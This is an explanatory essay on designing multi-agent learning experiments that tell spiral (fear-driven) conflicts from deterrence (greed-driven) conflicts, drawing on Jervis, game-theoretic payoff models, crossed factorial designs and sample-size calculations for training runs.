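# Telling spiral failures from deterrence failures in experiments with learning agents

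## Two ways a defensive choice can end in conflict

The spiral model and the deterrence model each explain how a war can break out although at least one side would rather have avoided it. The political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted them in chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, a state arms or makes threats to protect itself, its counterpart takes this for aggression and responds in kind, and two parties with little to quarrel about end up at war. In the deterrence model, a state gives way to an aggressor in the hope of satisfying it, but the aggressor concludes that the state will never fight and keeps demanding more until the state does. Jervis was writing about governments, but most of both accounts applies to any two agents that can harm each other and have to guess at each other's aims. Researchers now train software agents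 to share resources and to compete for them, and when two such agents fight, it is useful to know which of these mistakes, if either, caused the fight.

Suppose two farmers, Ana and Ben, draw water from one well through separate pipes, and either could cut the other's pipe. Ana, worried about a dry summer, fits a valve that can shut off Ben's supply, but she means to use it only if he attacks hers. Ben would be content with half the water, but he sees the valve and thinks she is about to take all of it. He cuts her pipe before she can act, and she cuts his. This is a *spiral failure* because both farmers preferred peace, and the fight began when one of them mistook a defensive move for a hostile one.

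Suppose instead that Ben wants the whole well and would take it if he thought he could get away with it. Ana, hoping to keep things friendly, removes the valve and says nothing when he draws more than his half. Ben decides that she will put up with anything and cuts her pipe, and she responds by cutting his. This is a *deterrence failure*, in which a greedy agent starts a conflict because it believes that the defender will not resist.

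The two Bens act on different beliefs. A *security-seeking* agent prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other and attacks only out of fear, so its choice depends on *attributed hostility*, the probability it assigns to its counterpart being greedy or about to attack. A *greedy* agent gains from exploiting a counterpart that does not resist, and is held back by *perceived resolve*, the probability it assigns to its counterpart fighting back. Ana's *posture*, the stance that Ben can see, tends to move both beliefs together. Firmness (arming, threatening, retaliating) raises them, and conciliation (disarming, conceding, forgiving) lowers them. The valve frightened the security-seeking Ben into attacking, but it might have deterred the greedy Ben. Removing it encouraged the greedy Ben, but would have calmed the security-seeking one. The two cases therefore need opposite remedies, and Ana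 cannot choose well without knowing which Ben she faces. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, described the argument between supporters of the spiral and deterrence models as less a clash of theories than a disagreement about what the opponent wants.

The remedies are only partly opposed. Jervis thought that a state in doubt should look for policies that combine credible threats with credible reassurance and would not fail disastrously if its guess were wrong, though he conceded that neither politicians nor academics had really worked out how. A padlock on Ana's own pipe might be one such policy, because it makes an attack harder without putting Ben's water at risk.

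### Who gets what wrong

Accounts of the two models differ on which misperceptions lead to conflict. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout based on Jervis's chapter, identifies one misperception in the spiral model, where the side that makes threats wrongly expects them to improve the other side's behaviour. It identifies two in the deterrence model, where one side wrongly expects its concession to improve the other's behaviour, and the other side then wrongly dismisses its later threats as bluff. Jervis's own 1988 version emphasises how each party sees its opponent. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility, while in the deterrence model, an aggressor underrates the defender's willingness to fight.

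These versions are broadly compatible. Ana misjudges the effect of her valve because she knows she means no harm and assumes Ben knows it too, while Ben misjudges the valve itself. Jervis found Ana's assumption common among statesmen. One of his examples is Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who argued that America should arm when in doubt about Soviet intentions because, if the Soviets proved peaceful, it would lose only money. His argument leaves out the possibility that American arms might frighten a peaceful Soviet Union. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) repeats the usual examples of the two models, the arms races before 1914 and Chamberlain's concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938. Jervis warned, however, that the models only approximate the wars that inspired them.

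The word "spiral" needs pinning down, because people use it for any conflict that feeds on itself. The political scientist Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, separates three processes:

- A state knows that its defences will alarm others and builds them anyway, because it sees no other way to be safe. Nobody is mistaken, and Van Evera calls this a tragedy.
- A state believes that threats generally make others back down, and when they fail to, it threatens harder.
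- A state does not grasp what others care about, treads on their interests without noticing, and takes their anger for unprovoked malice. Van Evera's examples include the American advance towards the Yalu river, on China's border, in 1950.

Van Evera keeps the name "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception drives, and calls the tragic kind "security dilemma" conflicts. The definition of spiral failure given above follows him in requiring a mistake, but it is narrower. Both agents must prefer peace, and the mistake must be that one of them took a defensive move for a hostile one. This excludes a bully who threatens for gain and misjudges the response. The mistake counts even if it was reasonable. Ben may have had good grounds for suspecting Ana and still have been wrong about her.

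### The same record from different causes

In either story, an inspector who visited the well afterwards would find two cut pipes and hear from the neighbours that Ben cut first. The number of attacks, their order and the damage can all match, so counting conflicts cannot separate spiral failures from deterrence failures. Learning about the valve does not settle the question either, because a greedy Ben could have taken it for a bluff and attacked anyway. Jervis (2001) made the same point about the superpowers in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, arguing that identical hostile acts can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. He added that if behaviour alone gave the answer, states would presumably recognise their situation and try to deal with it.

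If the well holds enough water for only one farm's crop, and each farmer would rather fight than lose the harvest, they may also fight without either having misjudged anything. Jervis interprets the war between the United States and Japan this way. On his reading, Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, the United States preferred to fight rather than let Japan have it, and the exchange of threats largely revealed this existing incompatibility. The sequence still looks very much like a spiral, with tension rising through the 1930s up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Step-by-step escalation therefore doesn't prove a spiral failure either.

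These cases differ in what would have happened if someone had corrected the beliefs in time. The security-seeking Ben would have left the pipe alone if he had known the truth about the valve. The greedy Ben would also have left it alone if he had known the truth about Ana's temper, provided that he would lose more in a fight than he would gain from the water. Where the interests themselves conflict, correcting the beliefs would not have changed the outcome.

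Historians can only argue about such counterfactuals. Jervis concedes that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even with all the records open. A single case can also hardly refute a judgement that something was likely. Jervis suspected that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he noted that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so the cases they study are a poor basis for estimating how often suspicion is accurate.

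### Greed and fear as payoffs

We can describe the difference between the two Bens compactly with game theory. Each farmer either cooperates (leaves the other's pipe alone) or defects (cuts it). There are four payoffs: the reward R when both cooperate, the punishment P when both defect, the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the standard *prisoner's dilemma* as any game in which T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

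The *stag hunt* swaps the top two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so its ordering is R > T > P > S. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* gives the orderings of both games. The name comes from a story by Rousseau, which Jervis (1978) applied to disarmament in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. If all the hunters keep their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone likes stag best, so a hunter has reason to leave his post only if he doubts that the others will stay at theirs. Jervis observes that the prisoner's dilemma adds offensive incentives to these defensive ones.

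Two payoff differences measure the incentives to defect. *Greed* is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with it. *Fear* is P − S, the loss an agent avoids by defecting against a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses the words only for these differences and not for feelings, which is sensible when the players are programs. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), a paper on learning agents, classifies games by the same two incentives, with greed and fear together making a prisoner's dilemma, fear alone making a stag hunt, and greed alone making Chicken. The numbers below are example payoffs for two of these games from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017).

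| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that an agent gives to its counterpart defecting. Its expected gain from defecting instead of cooperating is then

(1 − p)(T − R) + p(P − S),

that is, greed weighted by the chance of meeting a cooperator, plus fear weighted by the chance of meeting a defector. With the stag-hunt numbers this comes to 2p − 1, so the agent attacks once it thinks an attack more likely than not, and a misread valve can tip it over. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers it comes to 1 whatever p is. In a single round of that game beliefs about the counterpart make no difference to what pays, which is why an experimenter has to choose the game with care.

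In these terms, a security-seeking agent has fear without greed, while a greedy agent may also have fear. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, preferred the label "greedy" to "expansionist" because a state can want to expand for safety as well as for gain. He argued that Jervis's two models overlook states that are both greedy and insecure. Firmness towards such a state may discourage its greed while increasing its fear.

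### How learning agents come to act

In a 1988 article, Jervis repeats a historian's remark that even the most anti-Russian members of Disraeli's cabinet would have felt reassured if they could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador. He adds that if the British had had such access, the Russians could have used it to deceive them, so the British would have had no reason to trust what they read. An experimenter is not a player and has no stake in deceiving either side. With software agents, the experimenter can reveal one agent's true payoffs to the other and rerun the encounter from the same starting point thousands of times.

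A reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward, by trial and error. In the experiments of Leibo and colleagues each agent had a neural network that estimated Q(o, a), the total future reward it could expect from taking action a on observing o, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Training nudged each estimate towards the reward r that the agent had received plus its best estimate for the situation that followed, o′:

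Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)],

where α sets the size of the nudge and γ (0.99 by default) the discount on later reward. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise a random one, to try out alternatives. In one of the games the agents collected apples worth one point each and could fire a beam that removed a rival for a while. Hitting a rival earned nothing in itself, yet agents learned to fire more often where apples were scarce. The firing rate alone does not reveal whether an agent shot to get the apples or to avoid being shot first. But the experimenters wrote the reward, fixed how far each agent could see, and set how fast apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed away. Nobody can do this to a cabinet, and a laboratory that pays people according to a payoff matrix cannot decide how much they care about the money or about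 each other. What the experimenters did not write was any opinion of the rival. Each agent treated the other as part of its surroundings, so an experimenter who wants to know its attributed hostility has to infer it.

A language-model agent uses a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and then trained further to follow instructions. A surrounding program describes the game in words, asks for a move, turns the answer into an action and adds the result to the next description. The model usually does not learn during play. The payoffs are numbers in its instructions, which it may or may not act on, so the experimenter has less control over this agent's goals than over the reward of an agent trained in the game. Without retraining the model, the experimenter also cannot change the text it learned from, which probably includes a good deal about prisoner's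 dilemmas. But the experimenter can control the text the model receives during the game, for example by erasing the record of earlier rounds or changing only one sentence about the counterpart. The experimenter can also draw many replies to the same description, or ask the model to estimate the likelihood of an attack, though its answer need not match whatever produced the move.

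## Choosing a game in which both failures can occur

An experimenter who writes the payoffs can rule out one of the two failures by accident. If no agent gains from exploiting another, a defender that looks weak will never invite an attack, so deterrence can't fail. A spiral can't occur if every agent does better by attacking whatever it believes, because fear of the defender then makes no difference. The game has to include both a Ben who wants half the water and a Ben who wants the whole well. Ana needs a defensive move that differs from an attack, such as fitting the valve, because otherwise Ben has nothing to misread. Ben needs a reason to strike first, and a weak defender has to lose more when attacked, or nobody would arm. Most of the formal models have only some of these features, so it helps to see what each one lacks before combining them.

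### Mistrust between agents that prefer peace

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, set out a one-shot *security dilemma* in which two players choose at the same moment between a dovish and a hawkish action. Each player is either normal or bad, and neither can see the other's type. A bad player always takes the hawkish action. A normal player has these payoffs, with l > 0 and g < 1:

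| Own action | Opponent dovish | Opponent hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| Dovish | 1 | −l |
| Hawkish | g | 0 |

A normal player's greed, g − 1, is negative and its fear, l, is positive, so two normal players are in a stag hunt.

Let μ be the probability that a normal player gives to its opponent being bad. Suppose it expects normal opponents to be dovish. By the earlier formula, its expected gain from the hawkish action is then (1 − μ)(g − 1) + μl. The dovish action is at least as good when this is zero or less, which rearranges to

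μ ≤ (1 − g)/(1 − g + l).

Above this cutoff, a normal player turns hawkish even though it expects every other normal player to be dovish. With g = 0.5 and l = 1, the cutoff is one third. Raising either g or l lowers the cutoff, so an experimenter can make the same suspicion harmless or dangerous by changing a payoff.

Peace requires both players to be below the cutoff and each to know that the other is. If everyone knows that Ana is normal but she thinks Ben is probably bad, she attacks out of fear, and Ben attacks because he can predict that she will. Even very little mistrust on both sides does not guarantee peace, because mutual attack remains an *equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own. Two learning agents could settle into it merely because each has come to expect the other to attack, which would be a damaging conflict between peaceful agents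 even though neither had misread a defensive move.

Suspicion can also spread through a population. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) give each player a private cost of aggression, drawn evenly from zero up to some maximum. Attacking a dove brings a gain, and being a dove in front of a hawk brings a larger loss. Players with very low costs attack whatever they expect the other player to do. Players with slightly higher costs attack because they might meet one of these, and so on up the scale. If the gain is 1, the loss 5 and the maximum cost 8, only one player in eight would attack an opponent who was certain to be a dove, but their formula gives an equilibrium in which one in four attacks. If the maximum cost is below 5, everybody attacks, so Ana's posture would make no difference to the attack rate in an experiment with payoffs like that.

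Acemoglu and Wolitzky's title names three kinds of imperfect information. *Mistrust* is uncertainty about an opponent's preferences or capabilities. Ben's error about the valve is of this kind, because he sees the valve clearly but is wrong about what Ana wants. *Misperception* is imperfect observation of an action, as when Ben hears Ana mending her own pipe and thinks she is sawing through his. *Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the opponent has observed or how much it now trusts you, as when Ana doesn't know that Ben heard anything. Acemoglu and Wolitzky remark that Jervis, despite the title of his book, writes more about mistrust than about misperception in their sense. An experimenter can vary the three separately by changing the mix of types, the accuracy of observations, and whether an agent can see what its counterpart observed.

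Misperception feeds mistrust. In a sequential version of the security dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees the move, except that a dovish action looks hawkish with probability π. If the second player expects normal first movers to be dovish, then after an apparently hawkish move its probability that the first mover is bad rises from μ to

μ/(μ + (1 − μ)π).

With μ and π both at 0.1, a single alarm takes the probability from 10% to about 53%, well past the cutoff of one third. Taking turns has an advantage, though. When the first mover's mistrust is low and false alarms are rare, mutual attack stops being an equilibrium, because the first mover can be dovish and usually expect a normal opponent to respond in kind. (If the players meet repeatedly, private misperceptions can produce lasting or recurring conflict.)

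The political scientist Andrew Kydd built his models of reassurance on the same kind of hidden type. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tests one of these models on people, using payoffs that make the types easy to compare. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperator, while a hostile player gets 1 and 2 respectively. Both types get 0 from mutual defection and −1 from cooperating with a defector, so they have the same fear and differ only in greed.

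In a single round with these payoffs, a benign player cooperates only if it thinks its counterpart is at least as likely to be benign as hostile. Kydd adds an earlier round with the same payoffs multiplied by a weight α. Suppose each player thinks the other has only a 20% chance of being benign. The payoffs then imply that if α is between 0.4 and about 0.67, benign players are willing to cooperate in the opening round, while hostile players prefer to defect immediately. Each player's opening move then reveals its type, and two benign players can cooperate in the second round. If the opening stakes are lower, hostile players gain by imitating benign ones, and if they are higher, benign players will not risk cooperating. Adding a small practice round to an experiment may therefore give the agents a way out of the spiral. If Ana can make a gesture of goodwill without risking anything, however,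 Ben may have no reason to believe it.

### An attacker with something to gain

Firmness cannot deter the bad player in the security dilemma, because it attacks whatever it expects. A deterrence failure needs a greedy agent that would hold back if it expected enough resistance. Acemoglu and Wolitzky provide one in their basic *deterrence game*, where the attacker moves first and the defender responds to what it sees. The attacker's payoff comes first in each cell:

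| | Defender dovish | Defender hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker dovish | 1, 1 | −z, g |
| Attacker hawkish | x, −l | 0, 0 |

Here x > 1 and z > 0, so the attacker would do better by attacking if the defender's action were fixed. The defender has the normal player's payoffs from before and wants to match the attacker's action. If it sees that action clearly, it fights back when attacked, because fighting gives it 0 and not fighting gives it −l. The attacker can work this out, so it doesn't attack, because it would get 0 from a fight and gets 1 from peace.

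Now let a dovish move look hawkish with a small probability π, as in the sequential security dilemma. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would treat every alarm as false and an attack would succeed. If the attacker always attacked, the defender would respond to every alarm and attacking would not pay. In equilibrium the attacker therefore attacks some of the time, and the defender retaliates after an alarm with probability

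r* = (x − 1)/(x − π(1 + z)).

With x = 2, z = 1 and π = 0.1, this is about 0.56. More false alarms lead to more attacks as well as more retaliation.

Training both agents together can make the effect of the attacker's greed easy to miss. In equilibrium, the attack rate depends only on the defender's payoffs and the false-alarm rate, so raising x, which makes the attacker greedier, raises the retaliation rate and leaves the attack rate unchanged. An experimenter who expected greedier agents to attack more often might conclude that greed had no effect. Holding the defender's behaviour fixed avoids this problem.

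Fights in the basic deterrence game are not deterrence failures in the sense used here, because the attacker has not underrated the defender's resolve. It knows the defender's payoffs and, in equilibrium, how often the defender retaliates. Acemoglu and Wolitzky deliberately assume that the defender prefers to retaliate, and leave aside strategists' long debate over whether such threats are credible. To make it possible for the attacker to underrate the defender's resolve, an experimenter has to add defenders who would rather give way than fight, and hide from the attacker which kind it faces.

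### One game with two thresholds

The numbers in the following example game are invented. Ana chooses whether to fit the valve. Ben sees her choice and then decides whether to attack. Ana is security-seeking and would fight back if attacked, but Ben knows neither fact.

The security-seeking Ben can give up 3 to disable Ana's equipment before she uses it. If he waits and she attacks, he loses 10. Let h be his attributed hostility, the probability he assigns to her attacking if he waits. He expects to lose 10h by waiting, so he disables the equipment when h is above 0.3.

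The greedy Ben gains 4 if he attacks and Ana gives way, and loses 6 if she resists. Let r be Ana's perceived resolve, the probability Ben assigns to her resisting. His expected gain from attacking is 4(1 − r) − 6r, or 4 − 10r, so he attacks when r is below 0.4.

Suppose Ben's attributed hostility is 0.2 and his perceived resolve is 0.3 before Ana acts. Fitting the valve raises them to 0.4 and 0.6.

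| Ben's type | Ana's position | Belief that matters | Payoff from attacking | Payoff from waiting | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | No valve | h = 0.2 | −3 | −2 | Waits |
| Security-seeking | Valve | h = 0.4 | −3 | −4 | Attacks |
| Greedy | No valve | r = 0.3 | 1 | 0 | Attacks |
| Greedy | Valve | r = 0.6 | −2 | 0 | Waits |

The valve provokes the security-seeking Ben and deters the greedy one. The attack in the second row is a spiral failure, and the attack in the third row is a deterrence failure. If either threshold were outside the range over which the valve moves the belief, one of these results would be lost. For instance, the security-seeking Ben would wait in both cases if pre-emption reduced his payoff by 5 instead of 3.

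Ben can revise his beliefs like this without being foolish or biased. Imagine 100 possible Anas, of whom 20 intend to attack and 30 would fight back (some may do both). Forty of the 100 fit valves, including 16 of the would-be attackers and 24 of those who would fight back. A Ben who sees a valve should then put attributed hostility at 16/40 and perceived resolve at 24/40, the figures above. If he sees Ana choose not to fit one, both beliefs should fall below their starting values, and neither Ben changes his mind. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) showed more generally that an arms build-up can rationally increase fear without any psychological bias. But arming has to be more common among the dangerous and the resolute than among the rest, because Ben would learn nothing from seeing a valve if every Ana fitted one.

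The illustration also leaves fear out of the greedy Ben's calculation. Glaser's objection that a state may be both greedy and insecure is a serious one here. Suppose that the greedy Ben would also lose 10 if he waited and Ana attacked, and that attacking her removes this danger. Once she has the valve, he loses 4 on average by waiting and 2 by attacking, so he attacks and the valve no longer deters him. With these beliefs, it deters him only if he would lose less than 5 from an attack by Ana. Agents with both motives are worth studying, but a designer who wants a clear contrast should start with a greedy agent that has little to fear.

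### What arming does to the payoffs

So far the valve has changed only what Ben believes. Real defences also change what happens in a fight, so Ben may respond to them without misreading anything. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, consider a country that buys a missile shield. The shield reduces what an attacker gains from a surprise attack and leaves the country better off if it suffers one. It also makes attacking first more tempting, because it protects the country from retaliation. In their model, buying the shield makes peace harder to sustain when each side knows all the payoffs. When the two sides have slightly different information, the shield can help because its owner has less need to strike first, but it is less likely to help the more the players care about the future.

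If Ana's valve gives her an incentive to attack, Ben may be right to fear her. The cleanest experiment therefore keeps Ben's payoffs and Ana's intentions the same whether or not she arms. If this makes the game too artificial, the experimenter should recalculate both thresholds after each move and check that Ana still prefers peace once she is armed. A purely defensive move, like putting a padlock on Ana's own pipe, cannot replace the valve, because Ben has little reason to fear it.

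The agents' information about the payoffs matters as well as their weapons. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) separates the *predatory* incentive, the gain from attacking an opponent that stays peaceful, from the *preemptive* incentive, the gain from attacking one that is going to attack anyway. When both players know the payoffs exactly, only the predatory incentive determines whether peace can be an equilibrium. When each has its own noisy estimate of what peace is worth, the preemptive incentive matters too, even if the noise is very small. An experimenter who tells both agents the exact payoffs may therefore remove much of the fear the experiment was meant to measure.

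### Games that leave one failure out

A prisoner's dilemma played once is unsuitable because each player's best choice is the same whatever they believe about the other. Ana's valve therefore can neither frighten Ben into attacking nor deter him from it. The game also has no security-seeking agent, since every player gains from exploiting a cooperator.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma makes players' beliefs about each other matter again, but it may also turn the game into a stag hunt. In one example, the payoffs are those used earlier (4 for exploiting, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited), both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever, and each round is worth 0.9 of the one before. Lasting cooperation is then worth 30, defecting first 13, mutual defection from the start 10, and being the victim of the first defection 9. Greed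 falls from 1 to −17 while fear stays at 1, so the repeated game is a stag hunt even though each round's payoff table is still a prisoner's dilemma. A designer should therefore calculate greed and fear from the value of a whole episode, using the agents' actual discount rate.

A pure stag hunt is unsuitable for the opposite reason. Nobody gains from attacking a peaceful counterpart, so Ana can disarm without tempting anyone, and she does best by looking as harmless as possible. An experiment that used only this game would always show that conciliation works.

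Hiding the opponent's type inside a single game preserves Ana's problem, which is that she does not know which kind of opponent she faces. An alternative is to use two games, the stag hunt for spirals and Chicken for deterrence. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) associates the stag hunt with aggression out of fear and Chicken with aggression out of a lack of fear, and the two games are useful for studying each motive on its own. But an agent that behaves differently in them may be responding to the different rules, and it also knows from the rules which kind of opponent it has.

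A game without a separate defensive move is unsuitable for these experiments, even if its payoffs are right. If the players can only cooperate or attack, Ana can show firmness only by attacking, and Ben is right to read that as hostile. The one-shot security dilemma has this limitation. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, makes a related criticism of models that treat an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which states can build weapons but cannot use them. In his own model, states decide each period whether to build and then, after seeing what the other built, whether to attack, which is the right order of moves for these experiments. But states in his main model know each other's aims, and striking first gives no advantage. Kydd notes that security seekers risk war with each other only if there is a first-strike advantage, so a designer who borrows Fearon's sequence of moves has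 to add that advantage and hide each side's aims from the other.

### Payoff conditions to check

For a game like the illustration, let c be the security-seeking opponent's cost of striking first and L its loss if it waits and the defender attacks. Let G be the greedy opponent's gain from an unopposed attack and K its loss if the defender resists. Before training or prompting any agent, the designer can check these conditions:

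- **Security-seeking opponent:** it prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a peaceful defender, and 0 < c < L, so that striking first is costly but still better than suffering an attack.
- **Greedy opponent:** G and K are both positive, and its own loss from an attack by the defender is too small to make it strike out of fear.
- **Defender:** it prefers peace to attacking, whether armed or not. It also loses less by resisting an attack than by giving way, so that an opponent who expects no resistance is mistaken.
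- **Moves:** the defender can arm without attacking, and the opponent can see this before deciding what to do.
- **Hidden facts:** the opponent knows neither the defender's aims nor its resolve, and some peaceful defenders arm while some resolute ones do not.
- **Thresholds:** arming moves attributed hostility from below c/L to above it, and perceived resolve from below G/(G + K) to above it.
- **Side effects:** arming leaves c, L, G and K unchanged, or the designer has recalculated the thresholds with the new values.
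- **Whole episodes:** all of these inequalities hold for total discounted payoffs, as well as for any single round.

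## Crossing the opponent's type with the defender's posture

In this game, Ana's firmness prevents attacks by greedy Bens but provokes attacks by security-seeking ones, so an experimenter who ran it with only one type would miss one of these effects. A *crossed design* runs every combination of opponent type and defender posture, so the experimenter can measure the effect of firmness separately for each type of Ben. Glaser took a similar approach to the theory in 1992, arguing that the political consequences of a military policy depend on the adversary's motives as well as the defender's strategy.

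### The four cells

At the start of each run, the experimenter randomly assigns Ben a type by giving him the payoffs of either a security-seeking or a greedy agent. A separate random draw sets Ana's posture to firm or conciliatory. As before, Ana prefers peace and would fight back if attacked. Ben doesn't know either of these things, but he sees her posture. Ana does not learn Ben's type, so she cannot choose her posture to suit it. The experimenter then records whether Ben attacks.

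It is better to record Ben's first attack than the total number of attacks. A firm Ana retaliates more, so the total would be higher in the firm cells even if Ben behaved the same way regardless of her posture.

The payoffs from the earlier illustration imply a prediction for each cell:

- **Security-seeking Ben, firm Ana:** conflict is common, and consists of spiral failures.
- **Security-seeking Ben, conciliatory Ana:** conflict is rare.
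- **Greedy Ben, firm Ana:** conflict is rare.
- **Greedy Ben, conciliatory Ana:** conflict is common, and consists of deterrence failures.

The predictions for a greedy opponent are better supported than those for a security-seeking one. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) gives deterrence as the standard prescription for a greedy state but writes that the solution for an insecure state is "not so simple". Conciliation calms a frightened Ben only if he takes it as a sign of peaceful aims, and he may suspect a trick.

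Suppose an experiment gives the following conflict rates, which are invented:

| | Firm Ana | Conciliatory Ana | Effect of firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking Ben | 50% | 20% | +30 points |
| Greedy Ben | 25% | 65% | −40 points |

The *interaction contrast* measures how far apart the two effects of firmness are. If p is the conflict rate in a cell, with S or G for the opponent's type and F or C for the defender's posture, the contrast is

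D = (p_SF − p_SC) − (p_GF − p_GC).

Here D is 30 − (−40), or 70 points. An experimenter who ignored Ben's type would see conflict in 37.5% of the firm runs and 42.5% of the conciliatory ones. The difference is only −5 points, so the experimenter might well conclude that posture hardly matters.

The pooled figure also depends on the mix of opponents. Firmness would appear to raise conflict by 9 points if 70% of the Bens were security-seeking, but to lower it by 19 points if only 30% were. Two laboratories could therefore use identical agents in different proportions and publish opposite advice about firmness.

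Medical researchers know this problem from *factorial trials*, which test two treatments at once by giving patients one, the other, both or neither. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of aspirin and an omega-3 fatty acid for preventing growths in the bowel. The trial compared everyone who took aspirin with everyone who did not, whether or not they took the fatty acid. This "at the margins" analysis needs fewer patients, but it assumes that neither treatment changes the effect of the other. The experiment with Ana and Ben is meant to measure such a change, so its main analysis has to compare the individual cells, which Kahan and colleagues call working "inside the table".

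The experimenter should also check the sign of each posture effect, because a large contrast does not prove that both failures occurred. If firmness raised conflict by 75 points with security-seeking opponents and by 5 with greedy ones, the contrast would again be 70, even though firmness had deterred nobody. If firmness raises conflict with both types, the greedy Ben may also be afraid, or Ana's firm posture may be too close to an actual attack. If it lowers conflict with both, the supposedly security-seeking Ben may have something to gain from attacking her. If it has no effect on either type, perhaps neither Ben noticed the valve.

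### How precise the contrast is

With n independent runs in each cell, each ending in conflict or peace, the standard error of D is

√[Σ p(1 − p)/n],

where the sum covers the four cells. For the invented rates and n = 100, this is 9.1 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, about plus or minus 18 points, so it runs from 52 to 88. The intervals on the two posture effects are about plus or minus 13 points each, and neither includes zero. The interval on the pooled effect is plus or minus 9 points and does include zero.

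The contrast has twice the standard error of the pooled effect, so measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many runs. Kahan and colleagues report that many factorial trials designed to test whether treatments interact are too small to do so. With 100 runs per cell and rates like these, an experimenter has about an 80% chance of detecting a true contrast of 25 points. Detecting a contrast half that size would take about 400 runs per cell, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains in a guide to reinforcement-learning experiments.

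### Why the training run is the unit

All this assumes that the 100 outcomes in a cell are independent. A training run is one pair of agents learning the game from scratch, and an episode is one play of the game from start to finish. A trained pair can play thousands of episodes with little compute, but those episodes are not independent observations, because they all involve the same two agents, with whatever habits they happened to pick up.

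*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to a single rat in a maze, and the algorithm that produced it to a subspecies of rat. Two agents produced by the same algorithm can differ because their networks started with different random weights or because they met different situations while learning. Someone who timed one rat a thousand times would know that rat well but learn little about its subspecies.

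Differences between runs can easily be mistaken for an effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the *seed*, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices. It then split the results into two groups of five. The groups differed with p = 0.0016, which most readers would take as strong evidence of a real difference.

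Medical researchers have a standard correction for this, because they sometimes assign whole clinics to a treatment, and patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the proportion of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters, which here are training runs. It is 0 if episodes from the same run are no more alike than episodes from different runs, and 1 if every episode in a run ends the same way. With m episodes in each run, Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, multiply the number of observations needed by a *design effect* of

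1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 episodes per run and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. Matching the precision of 100 independent outcomes therefore takes 1,080 episodes per cell, which is 22 runs (21.6 rounded up), or 88 runs across the four cells. An experimenter who trained only two pairs per cell and counted their 100 episodes as independent would report a margin of error of plus or minus 18 points when the real one was nearer 58.

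Adding episodes to each run soon stops helping. With 500 episodes a run instead of 50, the experimenter would still need 21 runs in each cell, because the extra episodes add data only on the same few pairs.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and for learning agents it may be too low. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a usual range of 0 to 0.20, with wide variation, but for groups of students rather than training runs. Two agents in training can settle into permanent peace or permanent attack, as happens in games with two equilibria, and then nearly all the variation is between runs. A correlation of 0.5 would require 51 runs in each cell, and a correlation of 1 would require the full 100.

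A pilot study can give a better estimate. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained 60 agents in a small grid world and retested each finished agent three times with fresh random numbers. This separated lasting differences between agents from luck in the test episodes. But very small pilots can mislead. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, the uncertainty on two tasks was larger with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to agree. Rutterford and colleagues mention the cautious option of assuming a high correlation, which may make the study larger than necessary.

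The simplest analysis calculates the fraction of episodes in each run in which Ben attacked, then compares these fractions across cells. Labelling each run "peaceful" or "warlike" instead would be a mistake. Reveron-Fonseca found that 11 seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rates, but a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task needed 93. The verdict changed for 8 of 30 saved agents when he replayed them with new random numbers.

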